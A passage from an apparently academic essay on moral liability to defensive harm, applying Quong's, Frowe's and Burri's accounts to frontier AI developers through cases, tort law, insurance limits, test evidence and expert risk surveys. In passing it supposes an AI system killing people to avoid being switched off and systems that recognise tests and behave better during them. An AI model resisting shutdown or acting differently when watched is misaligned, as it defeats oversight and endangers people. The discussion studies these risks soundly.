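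A norm of this kind might give people back some control, because they could learn which signals to avoid. Someone who points a replica gun at a stranger has chosen to send a signal, but it is less clear that the twin has, since he can't help looking like his brother and doesn't know that his brother has escaped. If the norm left him unprotected, he would bear a risk that most people never face.

### Control for the person who attacks

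Quong's argument is about the control right-holders have over their own rights, whereas Burri is more concerned with how much control people have over whether they *violate* a right.

Defenders of the moral responsibility account usually treat liability as a matter of distributive justice. When someone has to suffer harm, they ask who could most fairly bear it. Burri objects that such fairness depends on much more than the present emergency. Suppose that the pedestrian is 85 and has had a life full of opportunities, while the driver is 30 and has only just begun to escape the effects of a severely disadvantaged childhood. It might then be fairer overall for the pedestrian to die, but that seems irrelevant to whether the driver is liable. Burri makes a similar point against theories that appeal to desert. If a passer-by attacks a gardener for no good reason, the passer-by is liable even if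 the gardener has done horrible things in the past and deserves worse.

On Burri's alternative, liability is part of how we enforce our rights. A right against harm comes with permissions to prevent people from violating it, and anyone about to violate it loses some of their protection so that others can stop them. Quong also takes this view, but he and Burri disagree about what it takes to violate a right.

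Any answer involves a trade-off. If people can violate your rights by accident, your rights protect you well, but other people have little control over whether they violate them. Thomson's account is at one extreme, because it implies that someone the wind blows onto you violates your rights without doing anything. The culpability account is at the other. On that account, people can avoid violating rights by acting blamelessly, but their victims have much less protection. The moral responsibility account lies in between, and Quong's is a little closer to the culpability account.

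Burri thinks both of these intermediate accounts give people too little control. Lowering someone's moral status is a serious matter, so we should be able to justify it to that person. We can easily do this with a culpable attacker, by telling him that he did what morality forbids and that nobody would be in danger if he had acted as he should. But if Resident asked what he should have done differently, we would have to admit that he acted permissibly on his evidence. Burri finds it hard to see how such an act could make him liable.

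The twin had no control over the situation either, and he may die because of it. Burri replies that the twin's death would be bad luck, and nobody would have lowered his moral status first. That is true, but Otsuka's rejoinder to Quong seems to apply here too. The twin presumably cares more about surviving than about dying with his moral status intact.

Burri suggests tying liability to *subjective impermissibility*. People would be liable if and only if their act is impermissible either on the available evidence or in light of their own beliefs, and also threatens objectively unjustified harm. Neither Resident nor the careful driver would be liable, so Burri agrees with Quong about the driver but not about Resident.

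Someone can meet this requirement without being blameworthy. If someone holds a gun to your head and orders you to kill an innocent person, you may have a full excuse for obeying. But killing the person is still impermissible given your evidence, and a decent person would be painfully aware of that. Burri therefore holds you liable, which fits the ordinary thought that you would violate your victim's rights.

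Beliefs matter more on this proposal than on Quong's account. Suppose a driver is irrationally convinced that his brakes have failed, though his car is in perfect order. He sets off anyway, and a freak accident sends the car towards a pedestrian. Quong would find nothing wrong with the trip, given the driver's evidence, but Burri would hold the driver liable because driving would have been wrong if his beliefs had been true.

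The proposal's verdict on Duped Soldiers is hard to accept. The soldiers act permissibly relative to both their evidence and their beliefs, so they are not liable, and Burri accepts that the peacekeepers must not interfere. If a handful of soldiers were about to kill hundreds of villagers, the peacekeepers might still have a lesser-evil justification, but they would have none if the numbers were about equal. Burri shares Quong's intuition that the peacekeepers should step in, but does not think it outweighs the argument from control. Burri also doubts that any account could be simple, well supported and in line with our intuitions about all the difficult cases.

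### What this means for AI developers

The dispute among Otsuka, Quong and Burri affects how far one can apply Quong's account to AI, though none of them is writing about it. On that account, if two developers both sincerely misjudge a danger, only one might be liable, because only that developer's conduct depended on treating other people as if they lacked rights. If Otsuka is right, Quong's theory of rights can't support holding Resident liable but not the driver. The distinction between sincere and disrespectful risk-taking would then no longer determine who is liable.

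Something else would have to settle whether the developer is liable. Those who kept Quong's account would ask whether other people could reasonably have demanded that the developer stop. Those who preferred Otsuka's would ask whether the developer chose a foreseeably risky activity that went on to threaten unjust harm. The Reassured Developer, whose careful tests gave misleading results, might well escape liability under Quong's account but not under Otsuka's.

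However, Otsuka's argument would not excuse developers as easily as it excuses Resident. Resident expects to die if he holds back, so it is unreasonable to demand that he do so. A developer who delays a release might lose money or a lead over competitors, and the public might wait longer for the benefits. But the developer would normally survive the delay and could use it to run more tests.

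## Is building frontier AI like careful driving?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, impose risks on people who have not accepted them. Careful drivers do this too, and on Quong's account they are not liable even when their cars are about to kill someone. A developer might therefore argue that it is not liable either, because careful AI development is like careful driving. Quong and his critics don't discuss AI, so testing this defence means extending what they say about cars, light switches and tigers.

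### The practice argument

Driving foreseeably kills people, so Quong has to explain why even a careful driver may set off. His practice argument is that prudent driving is permissible as a general practice because it meets three conditions:

1. Its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups rather than others.
2. The harm is incidental, meaning that it is a side effect and not something the driver wants or uses.
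3. The risk is acceptable in light of the benefits that everyone gets from the practice.

Quong counts people who don't own cars among those who benefit from driving. Friends and bus drivers take them places, lorries bring them goods, and their jobs depend on economies that rely on roads. He thinks everyone, at least in industrialised societies, benefits roughly equally. Because careful driving meets these conditions, Quong concludes that the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home.

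The argument covers only drivers who take proper care. In *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, Burri (2020) says this includes being trained, adjusting speed in bad weather, and not driving when drunk or sleepy.

### Does AI development meet the conditions?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would meet the first condition almost perfectly, because no group would escape it, including the developers. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil grants that the risk to their own lives gives developers a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than the deaths of eight billion people would warrant.

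Smaller harms would be less evenly spread. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some chatbot users have mental-health problems, and describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. If an AI system helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients would suffer most.

AI also differs from driving in who creates the risk. Most adults drive or get others to drive for them, so they impose risks on each other. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and they impose risks on everyone else. This looks unfair, but Quong's first condition doesn't address it, because that condition concerns only where the risks fall. He could add a requirement that people impose similar risks on each other. But then the argument would no longer cover the pedestrian who never travels by car, and Quong wants it to cover her.

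AI developers usually meet the second condition. They gain nothing from a catastrophe, and if a criminal uses their system to attack a power grid, the criminal, not the developer, intends the harm. Even if an AI system killed people to stop them from switching it off, their deaths would be a means to the system's goal but a side effect of what the developer was doing. An exception would be a company that released a half-tested system to learn from the accidents it caused. The company would be using the people it endangered as a source of information, so the practice argument would not apply.

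The third condition is harder to assess. Ramakrishnan makes a good case that the benefits of AI reach far beyond the people who pay for it. Foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind frontier AI, are like computers or the internet in this respect. A chatbot that helps a doctor reach the right diagnosis benefits a patient who may never have used one, much as a lorry benefits someone who can't drive.

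However, these benefits may not come from the part of AI development that creates the risk. Ramakrishnan warns against asking at too general a level whether AI is beneficial. Even if building fully autonomous, generally capable agents does more harm than good, releasing advanced systems for medical diagnosis probably does not. By the same reasoning, a company can't justify building such agents by citing the benefits of diagnostic systems.

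It is also unclear whether everyone would benefit roughly equally. Ramakrishnan thinks AI might cause widespread unemployment and worsen inequality. Someone who loses their job may still gain from better medicine, but probably much less than the company's shareholders do.

The risk must also be small enough. We know that careful driving is fairly safe because we have a record of a great many trips. We have no such record for AI catastrophes, and AXRP's guest acknowledged that people who study AI safety disagree deeply about how likely these catastrophes are.

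It is also less clear what a *careful* developer would do. Weil said in 2024 that even the leading companies did not really know how to build safe systems. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that best practices were emerging but that courts had yet to work out what care developers owed. California and New York have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose their precautions against some of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, but a duty to disclose does not settle which precautions are good enough.

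Burri considers a sense of foreseeability that makes the difference clearer, in which harm is foreseeable if it would come as no surprise. A careful driver would rightly be surprised to learn that a trip to the cinema was about to kill someone, but a drunk driver would not. Many frontier developers have publicly promised to guard against severe misuse of their systems, so they would have less reason to be surprised if it happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues think such acknowledgements would help persuade a court that the misuse was foreseeable. Still, people also take precautions against things they rightly consider very unlikely, so a promise to guard against a disaster doesn't show that the risk is high.

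### One pedestrian or eight billion people

Frowe imagines a driver whose trip to the cinema has a 1 in 100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life. For simplicity, we assume that the pedestrian dies if this happens. We compare the trip with two hypothetical AI projects, each of which would kill either nobody or all eight billion people on Earth. The low-risk project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, and the high-risk project has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

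| | People at risk | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Expected cost at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip to the cinema | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | $100 |
| Low-risk project | 8 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| High-risk project | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $80 trillion |

The expected number of deaths is the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of dying. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, according to Weil's interviewer, Daniel Filan. At that value, Frowe's driver imposes an expected cost of $100, which is more than most people would pay to see a film. An ordinary careful trip must be much safer than the one Frowe imagines. According to a report Ramakrishnan cites, large American technology companies will spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026. The expected cost of the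 low-risk project is higher than that.

Quong's theory is about what each person can reasonably demand. The low-risk project is as likely to kill the pedestrian as the driver's trip is. If she can't demand that the driver give up a film to spare her this risk, she can hardly demand that a developer give up something much more valuable. The same is true of everyone else. If we consider people's claims one at a time, the low-risk project is at least as easy to justify as driving to the cinema, even though its expected death toll is eight billion times as high.

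The high-risk project is different because each person's chance of dying is a hundred times greater. A pedestrian could surely demand that someone not drive to the cinema if the trip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her. If we consider claims one at a time, the result therefore depends on how much risk each person faces, but not on how many people face it.

Quong could reply that dying along with everyone else is worse for each person than dying alone. Parents who die in a car crash can at least hope that someone will look after their children. This gives the pedestrian a stronger complaint about the low-risk project than about the trip, but it is hard to believe that her complaint is billions of times stronger. The reply also leaves out the future people who would never exist.

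Another option is to add people's claims together. Quong's list of what makes a demand reasonable does not mention how many people are at risk, but he says the list is not exhaustive, so he could add this. The practice argument also appeals to the benefits that "all of us derive" from driving, and if we add up everyone's benefits, we should presumably add up everyone's risks too. But then the pedestrian might have no right against a 1 in 100,000 risk when she faces it alone, and gain one when billions of strangers face it with her, which is strange if the right is supposed to protect her.

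Perhaps the number of people at risk is a reason against the project that does not depend on anyone's rights. The low-risk project could then be wrong without wronging any particular person. But Quong's account requires someone's right to be at stake, so the developer would not be liable for going ahead. The developer might be liable on Bowen and Goodrich's view, which drops this requirement.

The developer's case is strongest if we read the third condition differently, as comparing each person's risk with that same person's benefit. At $10 million per death, a 1 in 100,000 risk costs each person $100, and a 1 in 1,000 risk costs each person $10,000. An AI project might plausibly be worth more than $100 to almost everyone, for instance by improving their medical care. The low-risk project would then pass, but the high-risk project would have to do a hundred times as much good for each person,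 including those with little access to technology.

### Can a whole practice justify a single act?

Frowe rejects the practice argument because she thinks the benefits of a whole practice can't justify a single risky act. She finds it odd that Quong counts the benefits of driving in general but only the risk of the particular trip. On his view, a driver can't justify setting off on a dangerously icy road by saying that driving is usually safe. Frowe thinks we should also consider only the benefits of the particular trip.

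Frowe illustrates this with a surgeon who has to turn on a light to save a patient's life. An explosion at a power station is causing power surges, so there is a 1 in 100 chance that flipping the switch will give someone else moderate burns. She stipulates that the operation justifies this risk. But it would not justify someone at home imposing the same risk to light their hallway, even though both are flipping a light switch. Similarly, a company that makes an AI system for producing novelty videos can't justify its risks by citing the tumours that another company's system finds.

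On Frowe's view, people who impose the same incidental risk for the same benefit are equally justified, whatever they are doing. Suppose an afternoon of horse-riding or legal hunting is as enjoyable as the film and has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of harming the pedestrian. If she has no right against the driver's trip, she has no right against the ride or the hunt either. It makes no difference that buses and deliveries make driving more useful to society. If the driver is on his way to murder his wife, the trip is unjustified no matter how carefully he drives.

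A supporter of Quong could answer that we can't check everyone's reasons for driving, so it is best to allow all careful trips. Frowe agrees that policing people's reasons might cost too much or invade their privacy. But she replies that this shows only that we shouldn't stop people from taking unjustified risks, not that the risks are justified.

This seems right about the murderer, but Frowe also relies on a general consideration to explain why people may take risks at all. She suggests that our lives would be too restricted if we could never endanger anyone, or could do so only in ways that benefited everyone. This argument supports a general freedom to take small risks and doesn't depend on how much good a particular trip does. So Frowe and Quong may disagree more about which general considerations matter than about whether any do.

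Frowe's objection may be less damaging to AI developers than to drivers, because a single trip to the cinema benefits very few people, whereas millions might use a single AI system. But a developer could count only the benefits of releasing that particular system, which would be small if doctors already have an older, safer system that works nearly as well. Frowe also thinks there is plausibly a limit to the risk we may impose on others unless we are trying to avert serious harm. A developer who claims to be averting serious harm is offering a lesser-evil justification, which is a different defence from the practice argument.

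Frowe accepts that other trips can provide evidence about how dangerous this one is likely to be. Earlier AI systems provide weaker evidence about a new system, because it may be able to do dangerous things that they could not.

### Being willing to bear the costs

Frowe proposes an internalisation model, on which people may impose small risks on others for their own ends only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable costs. Suppose that Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his own, and his car crashes into Alice's fence. He can't refuse to pay for the fence by arguing that driving is good for everyone. Alice would also have been allowed to damage his car to protect the fence, if this was proportionate, and she would have owed him nothing.

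The same reasoning applies to Conscientious Driver. The pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, but she has a right that he not kill her. If she defends herself, he may not fight back, since that would force her to bear the harm from his trip. Quong, by contrast, does not separate rights against risks from rights against harms in this way.

Frowe thinks that, under the internalisation model, people who take risks become liable only when the risk would otherwise result in unjust harm and proportionate force would prevent it. By this reasoning, nobody may attack a developer for starting to train a system, just as nobody may attack a driver for setting off to the cinema.

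Quong rejects the idea of internalising costs in his book. He thinks that compensation, unlike liability to defensive harm, is about distributing costs fairly. He also doubts that defensive force distributes costs well enough to make a risky activity permissible. Suppose an activity were permissible only because victims could pass on their costs through compensation. If they could get compensation in only 40 percent of cases, we would have to prohibit the activity in the rest. Self-defence is similarly unreliable, because many victims have no chance to defend themselves.

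Frowe replies that victims have both remedies available. Alice may defend her fence, or she may let Bobby hit it and claim the cost of repairs. Driving is permissible as long as a high enough proportion of potential victims can avoid bearing the full costs.

Burri raises a different worry, about fairness to the person who takes the risk. Burri argues that we can appeal to people's responsibility for their choices only if they know what burdens they will have to bear and have chosen against a background of substantive equality of opportunity. A driver with little money and no other way to get to work might have a complaint. A large AI company would find it harder to complain, since it has lawyers and could afford to do something else.

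A catastrophe that killed everyone would rule out both of Frowe's remedies. Nobody would be left to claim compensation, and harming the developer would probably not stop a system that was already out of control. Compensation can't bring back a dead pedestrian either, but road accidents happen separately, so the victim's family can still claim it and most other people never need to.

The low-risk project therefore seems impermissible on Frowe's model, though she does not discuss such cases. The developer could not defend it by pointing out that they would die too, because everyone else would still suffer the harm of their own deaths. An offer to pay compensation would also be a weak defence if nobody could ever collect it.

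This need not prohibit every activity with even the slightest chance of killing everyone, if we weight potential victims by how likely they are to be harmed. A project with a one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people adds only 0.008 expected deaths, so other accidents, for which people could claim compensation, might account for nearly all of the expected harm. With the low-risk project, by contrast, those accidents would have to be extraordinarily common to outweigh 80,000 expected deaths that nobody could compensate.

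Frowe applies her model only to people who take risks for their own benefit. She suggests that people the community has appointed to help fulfil its duties, such as paramedics, might be exempt. A company developing AI to cure diseases might claim this exemption, but nobody has appointed it. A government project would have a better claim, but only on behalf of its own citizens, since the rest of the world would face the same risk without having appointed anyone.

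### Tigers and strict liability

Quong distinguishes driving from abnormally risky activities, such as keeping tigers, which he suggests might be permissible only if the costs can be distributed fairly. For example, a tax could fund compensation for people who are injured even though the tigers' owners were careful. Building frontier AI looks more like keeping tigers than like driving if its risks are substantial and nobody knows how to make them very small.

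Frowe thinks that if keeping a tiger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hurting someone, we should treat it like anything else with the same risks and benefits. She also points out that many activities, such as playing frisbee in the park, are neither abnormally risky nor beneficial to everyone. Frisbee isn't very important, and people could easily give it up, so Quong's criteria make it hard to explain why others can't demand that they do. Frowe thinks the best explanation is that frisbee players are willing to pay for any harm they cause. An AI toy with no wider benefits would presumably need the same explanation.

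Tort law has a category similar to Quong's. People who cause injuries usually have to pay only if they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. But some activities are subject to *strict liability*, where people have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues give as examples keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how great the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

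Frontier AI could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. Courts also tend not to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that they have already sold. Ramakrishnan points out that, under an influential restatement of American tort law, an activity can't be abnormally dangerous if it is in common usage, and dangerous AI capabilities are likely to become more common as more companies develop them. This would be an odd moral test, because keeping a tiger is no safer when many people do it. The test makes more sense if common usage is a rough sign that an activity benefits most people, as driving does.

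Weil wants courts to treat the training and release of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. If developers have to pay for all the harm they cause, they have a reason to find out how to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions will work. In an 1880 passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, an English court similarly said that if the profits from using a dangerous machine would not pay for the damage, its use was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

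Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do even though they can't charge for all the good they do. For example, an AI system might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it might stop the system from teaching anyone programming. Or a developer might prevent its system from answering questions about safe doses of medicine, because a few people would use the answers to harm themselves. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

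Weil answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to block particular answers if it had to pay for the harm they caused. A subsidy would have to reward each useful capability in the right circumstances, and no government is likely to manage that soon. Ramakrishnan would therefore rely mainly on negligence, and let juries infer it when a system malfunctions badly, for example by urging a user to commit suicide.

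This is the closest these legal proposals come to the practice argument, since it uses benefits to other people as a reason not to make the developer pay. But it would not satisfy Frowe, because Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned with how different rules would affect what developers do, and a rule with good effects might still leave some people bearing costs they have a right not to bear.

### When nobody could pay

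Neither strict liability nor negligence can make a developer pay more than it has. Weil said that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, which would be enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could pay for losses in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty, but much larger catastrophes would be almost uninsurable.

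An AI catastrophe would be hard to insure for reasons besides the amount of money involved. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a classic list of what makes a risk insurable. Among other things, insurers must be able to assess how likely and how severe a loss would be, and there must be a limit to its size. An unprecedented catastrophe that might kill everyone seems to meet none of these conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that commercial insurers can't cover existential risks.

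Weil would solve this by making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that did not happen. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. In Weil's example on AXRP, a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of wiping out humanity. These risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the damages would come to $81 billion, about eight times what the largest insurance policies cover. Weil would spread this sum over all the accidents for which people could realistically sue.

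This would give developers a reason to be careful before a catastrophe, while people can still sue them. But courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful developer would not have to pay them unless the law changed. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because if the first serious accident killed everyone, the developer would never pay any damages.

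A developer could instead pay people in advance for the risk, at $100 per person for the low-risk project and $10,000 per person for the high-risk one. This would at least distribute the costs while everyone was alive, and it might meet Quong's condition for abnormally risky activities. But unlike patients who join a drug trial, the people receiving the money would not have agreed to the risk. If someone wouldn't accept $100 to take a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, sending her a cheque does not give the developer her permission.

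If there is no fair way to distribute the costs, and frontier AI belongs in the same category as tigers, then Quong's view suggests that people can reasonably demand that developers not impose a substantial risk of catastrophe. They would then have a right against it, unlike the pedestrian, who has no right against careful driving. But not every developer who imposed such a risk would be liable, because liability on the moral status account depends on the developer's evidence. If two developers released equally dangerous systems, one might still escape liability under the practice argument because its evidence indicated that the risk was as small as a careful driver's.

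## Are researchers liable if their evidence supports safety?

The Reassured Developer tests a system carefully, releases it on good evidence that it is safe, and turns out to be wrong. On Quong's account, this developer is not liable, even if the system is about to kill many people.

People may disagree about whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone is low enough, so suppose the developer's evidence puts the chance at one in a trillion. Suppose also that most people stand to benefit and that any deaths would be a side effect. Releasing the system is then permissible for the same reason as careful driving. The next step in Quong's test is to remove any evidence that a potential victim has lost a right, but here there is none. The developer's evidence is about the system, including how it behaved in tests and how easily someone could shut it down. None of it suggests that anyone has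 attacked the developer or agreed to face the danger. The release is therefore still permissible, and the developer has not forfeited any rights.

The number of deaths doesn't affect this verdict. In Day's End, A's burns are severe, but A still had no right that B leave the light switch alone. If the Reassured Developer's evidence was that good, the victims are in A's position. Other people could still switch the system off, whether or not the developer is liable, because destroying a company's software is a far lesser evil than letting people die.

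### Two honest mistakes

A developer's liability depends on what the developer was mistaken about. For example, two companies might each be testing an AI system that controls patients' insulin pumps and is about to kill a patient. The first has excellent evidence that its system almost never gives a dangerous dose, but a hidden fault in the testing equipment has made the results misleading. The second knows that its system will give about 1 patient in 100 a fatal dose. It has signed forms in which very ill patients appear to accept this risk in the hope of a better treatment, but a contractor forged the signatures so well that no reasonable check would catch it.

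Both companies were careful and sincere, but on Quong's account only the second is liable, because only the second relied on evidence that its patients had waived a right. A supporter of Quong can say that the second company exposed its patients to a danger that nobody may impose on people who haven't agreed to it, whereas the first company never treated anyone as having less protection than they had. The first company's patient might reject this defence, since neither patient agreed to die and each is about to die because a company reasonably believed something false. The cases make it tempting to agree with Clark that mistakes about danger can also make people liable.

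Defenders of the moral responsibility account would hold both companies liable if the harm was foreseeable. Burri considers a sense of "foreseeable" that just means conceivable, but then even harm from flipping a light switch would be foreseeable, because we can imagine any ordinary act ending in disaster. Burri suggests counting only activities that come with duties of care. Releasing an AI system plausibly qualifies, because developers have to test it first. The Reassured Developer would then be liable on the moral responsibility account, partly because the work calls for so much care.

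### Expertise and available evidence

In the Phone case, Quong doesn't count the bomb as foreseeable to Albert, because only an electronics expert would see that someone had tampered with the phone. This suggests that expertise raises the standard for AI researchers. Suppose the records of a safety test contain a pattern that would suggest to a trained researcher that the system recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A researcher who skims the records and misses the pattern still has evidence of danger, while an office manager who reads them does not.

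A company couldn't protect itself by employing people who wouldn't understand the results. Albert has no reason to think that his phone needs checking, but anyone who releases a frontier AI system knows that there is something to check. Someone who wants to knock down a wall in an old house may be unable to tell whether it holds up the floor above, but he knows that some walls do, so his evidence doesn't permit him to start before asking a builder. Likewise, if nobody at a company can tell whether its system is safe, that is a reason not to release it.

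Expertise is also divided among people. A specialist in training AI systems may not see that an answer describes a workable way to make a virus more infectious, though a virologist would. If the company employs both and could easily have shown the virologist the answer, it can't use the specialist's ignorance as an excuse.

Quong's account assesses each person on the evidence available to that person. If a researcher's colleagues hid a bad result from her, she might not be liable for her part in the release even if they were. If nobody could have recognised the danger, it wasn't foreseeable to anyone.

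### What outsiders can tell

Christie's worry that Betty can't tell whether Albert has studied electronics applies to AI companies too. Outsiders don't know which tests a company's staff ran but didn't report, or what its researchers could have noticed.

The problem is less severe for a company than for Albert, because much of a company's evidence consists of records, such as test results and emails. A court or an inspector could demand these records and check whether the company met Quong's standard, though perhaps only after the harm was done.

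Until then, someone who attacked a developer because they reasonably but mistakenly believed the developer was liable would be in Resident's position, and so would be liable on Quong's account.

Developers can reduce this uncertainty by publishing their evidence. Companies that build frontier AI commonly publish a *system card* with a new model, a document describing how they tested it. Testers typically check whether the model can give useful help with biological weapons or break into computers. They also try to get past its refusals, and look for signs that it deceives people or behaves differently during tests. Some companies let outside organisations run tests too. A more ambitious document, the *safety case*, sets out a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

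Readers of such a document can check its reasoning but usually can't tell what the company left out. If a company ran twenty tests and described only the eighteen that went well, its published evidence would support safety more strongly than its full evidence did. On Quong's account, the full evidence determines whether the company is liable.

### Evidence of safety and absence of evidence of danger

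When a test finds no danger, how strongly that supports safety depends on how likely the test was to find a danger if there was one. If you look for your keys in a small drawer and don't see them, they almost certainly aren't there, but you learn very little from not seeing them in a field at night.

We can put numbers on this. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that a system is dangerous, and let *m* be the proportion of dangerous systems that the test misses. For simplicity, assume that safe systems always pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

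*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 10 percent. If the test misses half of all dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 5.3 percent. If it misses one in ten, the chance falls to about 1.1 percent. For a pass to lower the chance to 1 in 100,000, the test could miss no more than about 1 in 11,000 dangerous systems.

Nobody has 11,000 dangerous systems to try a test on, but developers can deliberately train a model with a hidden fault and see whether testers who haven't been told about it find it. This gives them some idea of how much their tests miss, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

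Running more tests helps if they miss different dangerous systems. If two tests each miss one dangerous system in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. But if a dangerous system passes because it can recognise a test, it will probably pass both, so the second test will add little.

Drivers can rely on experience instead. If 300,000 similar trips pass without a death, we can be about 95 percent confident that the risk of a death per trip is below 1 in 100,000. Without such a record, AI developers need an argument based on what the system can do or how it works.

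The simplest argument for safety is that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. A program that can only play chess won't bring down a power grid, so for its developer *p* is tiny before any testing begins. But a more capable system could do serious harm if it tried or if someone misused it, so its developer needs evidence about how it will behave and how well the safeguards will work. That evidence is harder to get, and a clean test result is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker system.

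The Reassured Developer must therefore have more than a list of passed tests. A developer who has merely found no sign of danger might sincerely feel reassured, but on Quong's account that feeling does not exempt them from liability.

### What experts expect

Other experts' opinions are evidence too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They divided their probabilities among five levels of severity. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

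The experts gave an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carried on as they were. If organisations and governments made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average was still above 10 percent for five risks and at least 5 percent for all 24.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause a worse outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The paper compares their answers with those of an audience at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of the question before an event on the subject. The table also includes an estimate from a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues mention.

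| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with extra precautions |
| The same study | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | Mean 21%, or 12% with extra precautions |
| The same study | Catastrophe from AI systems with unintended goals | 2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with extra precautions |
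| Tournament forecasters | Human extinction from AI | This century | Roughly 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Mean 50.5% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of expert opinion. Among the researchers, the mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty, and that people disagree about what counts as "doom".

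Some people in the AI industry have recently given high estimates of the risk of human extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk 2026) quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

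These figures are hard to compare. At $10 million per death, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so Saeri and colleagues' thresholds for money and for lives differ by a factor of 100. A market crash could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

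Shendruk objects that no data support such probabilities. Saeri and colleagues likewise warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to how often such things happen. Neither point shows that the risk is low. A developer who dismisses other people's estimates as guesswork still needs evidence for a figure of one in a trillion.

### When experts disagree

None of these estimates is about a particular system. Someone could think that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone this century and still have excellent evidence that the system they are about to release won't. But they would also have to consider the release's indirect effects, such as whether it might push rivals to release their own systems too soon. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave this kind of competition a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed.

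But suppose 100 equally qualified experts do assess a particular system. Ninety-nine of them put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and one puts it at 10 percent. The average of their probabilities is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the one dissenter. The geometric mean of their odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives about 1 in 890,000. So the combined risk is either a hundred times greater than 1 in 100,000 or well below it, depending on the method.

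Neither method is obviously right. Averaging the probabilities lets one eccentric expert block almost anything, while the geometric mean makes it easy to outvote someone who may have noticed what everyone else missed. Knowing why the dissenter disagrees would help. The developer can give her opinion less weight if she hasn't seen the test results, but if she has seen them and can point to a flaw, it hardly matters that she is outnumbered.

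Experts with the same evidence sometimes disagree about what it supports. Quong's account seems to assume that there is a fact about whether the evidence makes an act permissible, but his theory of reasonable demands may help when the answer is unclear. The people at risk could demand that the developer act on the more cautious reading. That demand would probably be reasonable if it meant waiting three months for another test, but it might not be if it meant giving up the system for good because one expert in a hundred was unconvinced.

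### Malice and private alarm

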